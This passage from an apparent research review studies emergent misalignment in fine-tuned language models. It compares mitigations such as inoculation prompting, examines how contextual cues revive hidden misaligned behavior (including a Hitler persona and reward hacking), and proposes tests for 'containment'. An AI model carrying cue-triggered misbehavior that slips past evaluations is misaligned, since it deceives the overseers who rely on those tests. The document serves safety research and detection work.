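The code and the conversations looked very different, which could have made it easy for the models to learn a separate behavior for each. So the researchers also built a dataset of recipes that all had the same form, with poison only in the recipes for one category of dish. GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When three of the questions touched on the theme of the poisoned dishes, it gave misaligned answers 1.4% to 8.7% of the time. It scored the same as the original model on TruthfulQA, so that standard test would also have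 missed the problem.

Training on good data after the bad data worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. After all 10,000, misaligned answers fell to about 0.1% without the cue and 0.41% with it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so the remaining effect was real, but it was small and came from two of the eight questions.

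They also cite a less favorable result from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

Dubiński and colleagues explain these results by separating two changes that fine-tuning on bad examples can teach. The model can become worse in general, or worse only when certain features appear in the prompt. Adding good examples without those features discourages the first change, because a model that is worse in general fits them badly, but it doesn't discourage the second.

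Some of this conditional behavior existed before any mitigation. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, rising to 65% when the prompts evoked coding. The good data removed most of the general misalignment but much less of the misalignment tied to the cue.

### Inoculation prompting

A third mitigation leaves the bad answers in the data and changes the prompts. In separate papers called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the training prompts that requests the unwanted behavior, then remove it at deployment. If the instruction already makes the bad answers likely, the training error is small and the model's default behavior changes less.

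Two results support this explanation. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out the behavior more strongly before training tended to protect the model better afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings. Nadaf found that adding such an instruction to the bad data weakened the first training step's push toward misaligned answers, while a scrambled instruction of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. He did not continue the training to see how the models ended up.

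The method does lower ordinary misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues report that it cut misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in MacDiarmid and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. But Tan and colleagues had already noticed that test-time instructions, including one to write *secure* code, could bring the behavior back.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this on eight GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under an inoculation prompt. These models gave misaligned answers under several harmless system prompts, including some that asked only for honesty. The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not give misaligned answers under the same prompts.

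In another experiment, the training data mixed 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, models prompted in the format of those answers called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation worked in nine of ten training runs, and in seven of those the rate was 1% or less. But when the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100%, far higher than without inoculation. Instructions with the opposite meaning also raised it substantially. The range of prompts that bring the persona back seems to depend on the wording of the inoculation prompt, because with a different one, only very similar prompts did so.

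The educational version of the insecure code works similarly to inoculation, and its cues can also bring misalignment back. With these cues, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

Two changes to the training data reduced the effect of the cues. In one experiment, the models learned to give false answers to trivia questions, and the researchers tested them under the exact inoculation prompt:

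- **The model's own answers.** GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on false answers it had written itself, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer drew any.
- **Written reasoning.** DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 18.4% after training on another model's answers. In a version of the data where that model had reasoned before answering, the rate was 3.1% with the reasoning included and 6.3% with it removed.

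Both changes helped Qwen3-32B less. They make the experiment more like reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own reasoning and answers. Training on self-generated text may partly explain why inoculation did so well in reinforcement learning, which Dubiński and colleagues did not test.

Conditional misalignment is also sometimes too small to matter. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) repeated the trivia experiment on Qwen3-32B and found that only 3 of 721 responses were misaligned under a harmless cue. This agrees with the low rate Dubiński and colleagues had found for that model and dataset.

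### Attempts to weaken the cues

If every example is inoculated, the training data contains no good behavior without the instruction. Dymkiewicz and colleagues therefore set aside good examples amounting to 5% of the data and paired them with varied prompts that did not request the bad behavior. They repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of training, and inoculated the rest. The table shows what share of the coherent answers to 48 general questions a judge rated harmful.

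| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Inoculation | New method | Good examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 76.0% | 28.5% | 12.6% | 17.4% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 33.9% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Medical advice | 59.9% | 29.3% | 10.6% | 11.7% |

By this measure, the new method did about as well as training on good examples alone. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also scored harmful advice from 0 to 100 under six kinds of prompt that did not ask for it, some of which resembled the inoculation prompt. For finance, the average score was 79.1 with ordinary inoculation, 28.6 with the new method, and 3.9 after training on good examples. The financial model trained with the new method therefore gave far more bad financial advice than the one trained on good examples, even though it had no more broad misalignment. As with diluted adapters, a test of broad misalignment alone would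 have missed this.

Inoculating earlier in training does not avoid the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models learned to associate unsafe behavior with an invented word. Every related cue the researchers tried raised misalignment, and even a negated version of the inoculation prompt often did.

Editing the weights can similarly leave traces of misbehavior. Steering could overcome Nadaf's edit to the writing matrices, and an inoculation-style prompt also raised the edited model's misalignment margin past his threshold for detecting a return of the behavior. He tested this at only one steering dose.

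Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with a removable adapter. They train this adapter to show only the unwanted behavior, then freeze it. With it in place, they train a second adapter on the mixed data, and afterwards they discard the first. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection, so the benefit depends on what the first adapter has learned.

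In three setups where inoculation prompting had left cues that brought the misbehavior back, the researchers found no cues added by the basic version of this method. It also preserved less of the useful behavior in the data, and variants that preserved more let some cues return. Separation in the weights does help limit misbehavior here, but the researchers created it deliberately during training and checked it by testing behavior. They also had an automated auditor search for harmful prompts, and the prompts it found did not produce significantly more misalignment in these models than in the original. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence because a search can miss a cue that triggers misalignment.

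## What evidence would establish containment

If a search finds no prompts that trigger misbehavior, the result is hard to interpret until someone specifies which prompts the containment claim covers and how much misbehavior would refute it.

### A formal definition

Let h be a model fine-tuned on harmful examples. Let b be its matched benign fine-tune, the same starting model trained in the same way on good answers to the same prompts. Let X be a named set of off-domain inputs and C a named set of conditions. Write q_h(x, c) for the probability that h gives a misaligned answer to input x under condition c, and q_b(x, c) for the same probability in b. The misbehavior of h is contained, with tolerance ε, if

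q_h(x, c) − q_b(x, c) ≤ ε for every x in X and every c in C.

The model must also misbehave clearly more often than b inside the training domain. Otherwise a training run that failed to teach anything would count as perfect containment.

X has to be a list of inputs or a population that a tester can sample from, so "everything outside medicine" is too vague. X should vary the task as well as the subject, because Askin and colleagues found that misalignment often depends on the task. C covers whatever can change between the test and actual use, such as the system prompt, the conversation format, and any later merging or training.

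The comparison uses a benign fine-tune because comparing with the original model can be misleading. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt's 32B model answered ordinary questions in code 702 times out of 800. That is a large change from the original, but training on secure code also makes models answer in code, so the vulnerabilities in the data may not be the cause. If the benign data also made the model worse, however, comparing with b would hide the damage, so a developer should report q_h as well as the difference.

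The inequality counts only misaligned answers, so other kinds of spillover do not break containment.

No finite sample can show that a difference is exactly zero, so the definition has a tolerance. A containment claim must show that any difference falls within that tolerance; failing to detect a difference is not enough. Nadaf tried to show that an edit had no selective effect larger than 0.4 standard deviations. His estimate met this limit when he treated every test row as independent. But the 195 rows in one test used only 75 distinct prompts, and the 120 rows in the other used only 24 distinct items. When he recalculated with those prompts and items as the units, the margin of error extended beyond the limit. He could still say that he had found no effect, but not that any effect was small.

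### Separating broad effects from other misbehavior

A misaligned answer from a fine-tuned model may be one that the original model would also have given, or it may be part of what the training data taught. Domingues and colleagues designed their benchmark, EMERGE, to distinguish both cases from broad effects. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each of eight misbehaviors.

To account for prior behavior, they test the model on the same items before and after fine-tuning. If the rate of a misbehavior goes from r to r′, its score is

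Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r),

the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. To exclude in-domain generalization, they assign each item one of 15 subjects and drop the items that match the subject of the training data. A request for malware therefore doesn't count against a model trained on insecure code. If a dataset directly teaches one of the eight misbehaviors, they report the increase separately as a positive control. Twelve of the 13 datasets have matched benign versions, and training on these produced almost no change, so the test prompts alone don't explain the scores.

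Dividing by 1 − r makes some changes look large because the original models already gave deceptive answers to 46–70% of the deception items. From a starting rate of 60%, an increase of 17 percentage points would give a score of 0.425, the deception score of Gemma-4-31B. Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable and therefore more often wrong, so Domingues and colleagues flag any model whose average on three ability tests falls by more than five points while its misalignment rises.

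EMERGE detects effects that a narrower set X would miss. On average across eight models, training on misaligned mathematics answers produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions but raised the deception score by 0.31. But EMERGE only partly tests containment, because it excludes items by subject rather than by task, does not systematically vary the cues in the prompt, and averages each score over many items.

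### Output divergence and rare prompts

The most direct way to look for spillover is to compare the probabilities that h and b assign to the same answers. KL divergence measures the difference in nats, the units of natural logarithms, without a judge. If the divergence over whole answers to a prompt is D nats, the probability of any kind of answer, including misaligned ones, can differ between the two models by at most √(D/2). A divergence of 0.005 nats therefore limits the difference to 5 percentage points.

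That guarantee holds for one prompt at a time. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a harmful answer by 5 nats on one prompt in 1,000 and changes nothing on the rest. On the affected prompt, the harmful answer becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely, so a probability of 0.5% rises to about 74%. The average change across all prompts is only 0.005 nats. A fine-tune that raised the log-probability by 0.005 nats on every prompt would have the same average but would barely change the probability of a harmful answer on any of them.

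If such prompts occur once in 1,000, a random sample of eight has a 0.8% chance of including one, and a sample of 48 has about a 5% chance. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 prompts. Sampling more answers to the same prompts does not raise these chances. Nadaf's ablation during training left no misaligned answers among 2,100, but those answers came from 83 groups of prompts. Even if the groups were a random sample, and one answer were enough to expose a bad group, the result would only show that bad groups make up no more than about 3.5% of the population.

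A developer should report results for the worst prompts as well as the average, and should search most thoroughly among prompts likely to produce harmful answers. Li and colleagues found the most harmful answers on prompts whose activations were close to those of the training data.

Large divergence is weaker evidence than small divergence, because the model that answers in code would diverge greatly from the original on nearly every question even if none of its answers were harmful.

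### Answer preferences and judged answers

A misalignment margin is the log-probability of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of a fixed aligned one. It can detect changes long before they appear in sampled answers. Nadaf's original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 samples, so its judged misalignment rate was zero for every prompt, but its margins ranged from −328 to +133 nats.

On a few prompts, the original model already had a positive margin, meaning that it assigned a higher probability to the misaligned text than to the aligned one. These cases show a limitation of the margin, which compares two particular texts that a model will almost never write word for word. Nadaf chose each pair from 96 answers by the three published model organisms, taking the two of similar length whose judge scores differed most. Fine-tuning could make a very different harmful answer likely without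 changing the margin.

Judged answers are closer to what a user would see, but the scores can be coarse. Across 2,100 answers from one misaligned model, Nadaf's judge gave only ten different alignment scores, and more than four-fifths of the answers got either 20 or 30. Only scores below 30 count as misaligned, so the reported misalignment rate depended mostly on how often the judge gave 20 instead of 30.

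Any claim that misbehavior is absent needs a positive control, because a faulty judge can make every model look contained. Some researchers calculate a score from the probabilities of the first token the judge writes. Nadaf's judge writes numbers one digit at a time, so this method would have read a coherence score of 85 as 8. Every answer would then have fallen below the coherence threshold of 50, and the misalignment rate would have been zero for any model, with no error message. He found the problem before scoring any answers. As a positive control, he also required a published model organism to reach a misalignment rate of at least 15% under his judge before he relied on the judge. The model reached 24%.

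The two measures can give different results. In Nadaf's experiments, insecure code and its educational version had different first-step effects on the margin, but the judged answers did not differ. Bad and benign data from four fields had similar effects on the log-probability of misaligned answers, but led to very different rates of answers judged misaligned.

We should use the judged answers to decide whether misbehavior has appeared under the tested conditions, because the definition concerns the answers a model gives. The margin is more useful as a warning. If it rises more in h than in b while the judged rates stay equal, a different prompt or a little more training might be enough to make the rates differ.

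### Activation shifts

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested whether fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on off-domain prompts in the same way as on training prompts. The researchers fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with LoRA on risky financial advice or insecure code. They measured the shift for each prompt by subtracting the original model's activation at the last prompt token from the fine-tuned model's.

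They then found the k directions that best summarized the shifts on training prompts, and rebuilt the shift on each test prompt from these directions alone. With k = 128, the rebuilt and actual shifts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. So fine-tuning shifted activations on unrelated prompts largely within the same subspace as on the training prompts.

Test prompts whose original activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts also shifted more similarly. A curve fitted to this overlap explained 84% of the variation in the cosines at layer 32 and 26% at layer 64, the last layer. Overlap with random directions explained 3–4%.

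This is good evidence of spillover inside the model, but not of spreading harm. The experiment had no benign fine-tune for comparison, and training on good financial advice might shift activations similarly. The random control is easy to beat, since 128 random directions capture only about 2.5% of an activation's squared length in a model with 5,120 dimensions. The researchers also recorded activations only on the prompts, so the shifts exclude anything that happens once the model starts to answer.

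Researchers can also measure whether a shift points toward a misalignment direction, but the result depends on the text that the model reads. Drake and Eberstadt computed the cosine between the two on the answers from which they had estimated the direction. They then repeated the measurement on 200 answers that the original model had written to 20 other questions:

| Model trained on insecure code | Answers used to estimate the direction | Independent answers |
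|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.21 |

On the independent answers, every model seems to have moved away from misalignment. That includes the rank-1 model, which gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time. The order of the models is nearly the same in both columns, so comparisons between models may survive a change of text even when the signs do not. (In fine-tunes of the raw pre-trained model, the rank-32 shift stayed positive on both sets of answers.)

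Even a reliable measurement of activations would not establish containment. If fine-tuning shifts an activation by δ(x), the output changes by approximately g(x)ᵀδ(x), where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. A shift can be orthogonal to every known misalignment direction and still have a large product with g(x). It can also lie along a known direction and have no visible effect, as when Nadaf steered the original model at a dose of 0.10 and found no misaligned answers. Activation evidence therefore has the same gap as weight evidence, because it describes a change inside the model but not how that change affects the output.

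### Causal tests with matched controls

Ablation and steering partly close this gap because they measure the model's answers after an intervention. They are most useful for explaining why containment failed. If ablating a direction removes off-domain misbehavior, that direction helped produce it. In a model with no off-domain misbehavior, ablation has nothing to remove, so a more useful test is to push the model toward misalignment and check whether the misbehavior spreads.

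Drake and Eberstadt ran such a test on full fine-tuning with insecure code. They steered the 32B model toward the misalignment direction during training and removed the steering before testing. Over three runs, 12 of 2,400 answers were misaligned, the same number as without steering. Steering in random directions gave 14. The data rule out an increase of more than 0.35 percentage points. But steering also weakened the narrow behavior, so the steered model had less misbehavior to contain. The share of its code that was insecure fell from 19.5% to 15.9%, which is not clearly above the 13.7% for a model trained on secure code.

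A control has to match the intervention in everything except the direction under test, including how much of the model's activations it affects. Damage to the model's fluency can also distort the measured rate of misalignment. At a dose of 0.30, Nadaf's steering made 45.4% of all answers misaligned. At the next higher dose he tried, the rate fell to about 5% because hardly any answers were coherent. Of the coherent answers, 87% were misaligned.

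### Re-induction

Re-induction tests whether an edit has removed a misbehavior or only suppressed it, by measuring how hard the misbehavior is to bring back. Nadaf applied it to a version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that he had edited by projecting the persona directions out of the outputs of six matrices, the two that write to the residual stream in each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

He then steered the edited and unedited models along the leading persona direction at doses from 0 to 0.30, in steps of 0.075, and measured the misalignment margin on 75 prompts. He defined the onset as the lowest dose at which a model's average margin rose more than 4 nats above its own starting value. If the edit had removed the misbehavior, the edited model should have needed a higher dose to reach onset or responded less to each increase.

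| Model and steering direction | Rise in margin per unit of dose | Onset dose |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, persona direction | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited, same direction | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited, direction computed again after the edit | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Edited, random direction | 1.1 | not reached |

The onset was the same, and the edited model responded slightly more strongly. When Nadaf recomputed the persona direction from the edited model's activations, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace he had tried to clear. He describes the direction as having re-formed.

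That word suggests that the model repaired itself, which the experiment does not show. The edit changed what six matrices write, but other layers could still write along the persona direction, so the direction may never have left the activations. Steering also adds the direction straight to the residual stream, and the edit did not stop later layers from responding to it. An edit of this kind was therefore very unlikely to pass. The result is good evidence that the edit did not remove the model's capacity for misalignment, but weak evidence about other edits, such as one that changed how later layers read the direction.

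The threshold also matters. Nadaf first required the misaligned text to become as likely as the aligned text. No model, including the unedited one, reached that point at any dose, so the comparison was uninformative until he switched to a relative threshold.

Testing containment requires comparing the steering doses at which h and b reach the onset of misalignment, because even the well-behaved original model becomes misaligned under enough steering. If h reaches onset at a lower dose than b, the harmful training has brought the model closer to misbehaving, even if ordinary prompts do not reveal it.

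Drake and Eberstadt tried to bring misalignment back in their fully fine-tuned code model by adding the misalignment direction while the model wrote its answers. At most 0.25% of the answers were misaligned, but the test was inconclusive because their positive control, the original instruction-tuned model, also stayed near zero. The direction itself may have been the problem, since their independently built persona vector did affect the original model. Repeating the test with that vector on both the insecure-code and secure-code models would be more informative.

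### Contextual cues and further training

If the set of conditions C contains only ordinary prompts, the test will miss misalignment that depends on a cue. Dubiński and colleagues found such misalignment after several common mitigations. A tester can add prompts in the format of the training data, system prompts related to that data, and any instruction used for inoculation, along with its opposite. The tester also has to run the benign fine-tune with the same cues, because some of them might make any model behave badly. Passing supports containment under the cues tested, but an untested cue could still trigger the misbehavior.

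Further training needs its own test because developers often fine-tune models that have already been tested. Training h and b further on the same benign data, and repeating the off-domain tests at several points, would show whether the gap between them stays below ε. Soligo, Turner and colleagues removed the penalty and trained their narrow medical model on more bad advice, and it did not stay narrow. Dubiński and colleagues used benign data, but their model was already broadly misaligned. Neither experiment shows what benign training does to a fine-tuned model that has stayed narrow.

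### When weight evidence helps

Weight evidence bears on containment when it includes the Jacobian J(x), which links a change in the weights to a change in the output. If h and b start from the same weights and their updates are τ_h and τ_b, their outputs on input x differ by approximately

(τ_h − τ_b)ᵀJ(x).

The output can be a misalignment margin or the amount of a persona direction in the activations. Let û be the persona direction and a(θ; x) the activation at some layer for prompt x with weights θ. The amount is then ûᵀa(θ; x), and its gradient with respect to θ is the weight direction that most affects it. Nadaf notes that computing this gradient takes one backward pass per prompt, but did not use it for the weight edits.

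Tangent-space overlap can only count against containment, because it gives a minimum amount of spillover. But other parts of Awasthi and colleagues' analysis also yield a maximum. They define K as the average of J(x)J(x)ᵀ over the evaluation inputs, and they show that the mean squared error of the linear approximation is at most β²‖τ‖⁴/3, where β limits how quickly the gradients change as the weights move. By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square change in the output is then at most

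√(τᵀKτ) + (β/√3)‖τ‖².

Suppose β is 1 and the linear part is 0.01. For an update of length 0.1, the second term is about 0.006, so the total is at most 0.016. For an update of length 1, the second term is about 0.58, so the bound is almost useless. The calculation does not use the update's separation from other updates. A small τᵀKτ together with a short update would support containment.

The bound is an average over inputs, so it could miss one bad prompt in 1,000. It also requires a value for β, which would be hard to establish for a large language model. Finally, an auditor has to choose off-domain inputs to compute K, so the method loses the main attraction of inspecting weights, which is that no prompts are needed.

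A more practical use would be deciding where to test. An auditor could compute (τ_h − τ_b)ᵀJ(x) for a large pool of prompts, with the misalignment margin as the output, and sample answers to the highest-ranked ones. This might find rare failures with far fewer samples than random testing.

### Two published cases

One could plausibly claim that misbehavior has been confined or removed in both Nadaf's edited model and Drake and Eberstadt's full fine-tune on insecure code, though neither was designed to satisfy this definition. The edited model never had harmful fine-tuning, so its reference is the unedited model, and the comparison tests whether the edit removed the capacity for misalignment. The reference for the insecure-code model is the same 32B model trained on secure code.

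| Test | Edited 14B model | 32B full fine-tune on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow misbehavior present | Not run | Passed, weakly |
| Off-domain output divergence | Not run | Not run |
| Judged off-domain answers | Not run | Passed on eight questions, with ε = 0.5 points |
| Misalignment margin | Run only for the re-induction and cue tests | Not run |
| Activations compared with reference | Failed | Passed on one set of texts |
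| Causal test with matched control | Failed | Passed |
| Re-induction | Failed | Inconclusive |
| Contextual cues | Unclear | Not run |
| Further benign training | Not run | Not run |
| Weight evidence through the Jacobian | Not run | Not run |

The edited model's causal and re-induction failures come from the same steering experiment, so they are not independent. Its result with a contextual cue is unclear. The main text of Nadaf's paper reports that an inoculation-style prompt pushed the margin past the onset threshold without steering, but an appendix reports that the margin stayed below it. No judge scored any of the edited model's answers.

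The evidence for containment is stronger for the code model. Over four training runs, 0.34% of its answers were misaligned, 0.16 percentage points more than for the secure-code model, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.06 to 0.47. The upper end of that interval is within a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points but exceeds one of 0.1. The code model's activations shifted about as much along the misalignment direction as the secure-code model's did (average cosines of −0.073 and −0.065).

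The case is weaker because the model may not have learned much misbehavior. Pooled over three runs, 19.5% of its code was insecure, compared with 13.7% for the secure-code model. In the run that Drake and Eberstadt followed through training, the final figures were closer, at 10.8% and 9.7%.

The other is that the model rarely answered in prose. In three of the runs, 12 of 2,400 answers (0.5%) were misaligned, about a tenth of the rate for LoRA. But only about 357 of the 2,400 were coherent prose, and only prose answers can be scored as misaligned. The rate among the prose answers was therefore about 3.4%, compared with 6–7% for LoRA, so much of the apparent advantage came from answering in code. When Drake and Eberstadt halved the learning rate, the model wrote far more prose. It gave 7 misaligned answers in 800, compared with 1 for the secure-code model. That difference of 0.75 percentage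 points exceeds the tolerance, although the counts are very small.

A better test would include requests for prose in C and compare the insecure-code and secure-code models on a few thousand varied prompts. So far, the evidence supports containment for eight questions, under ordinary prompting and one training recipe.
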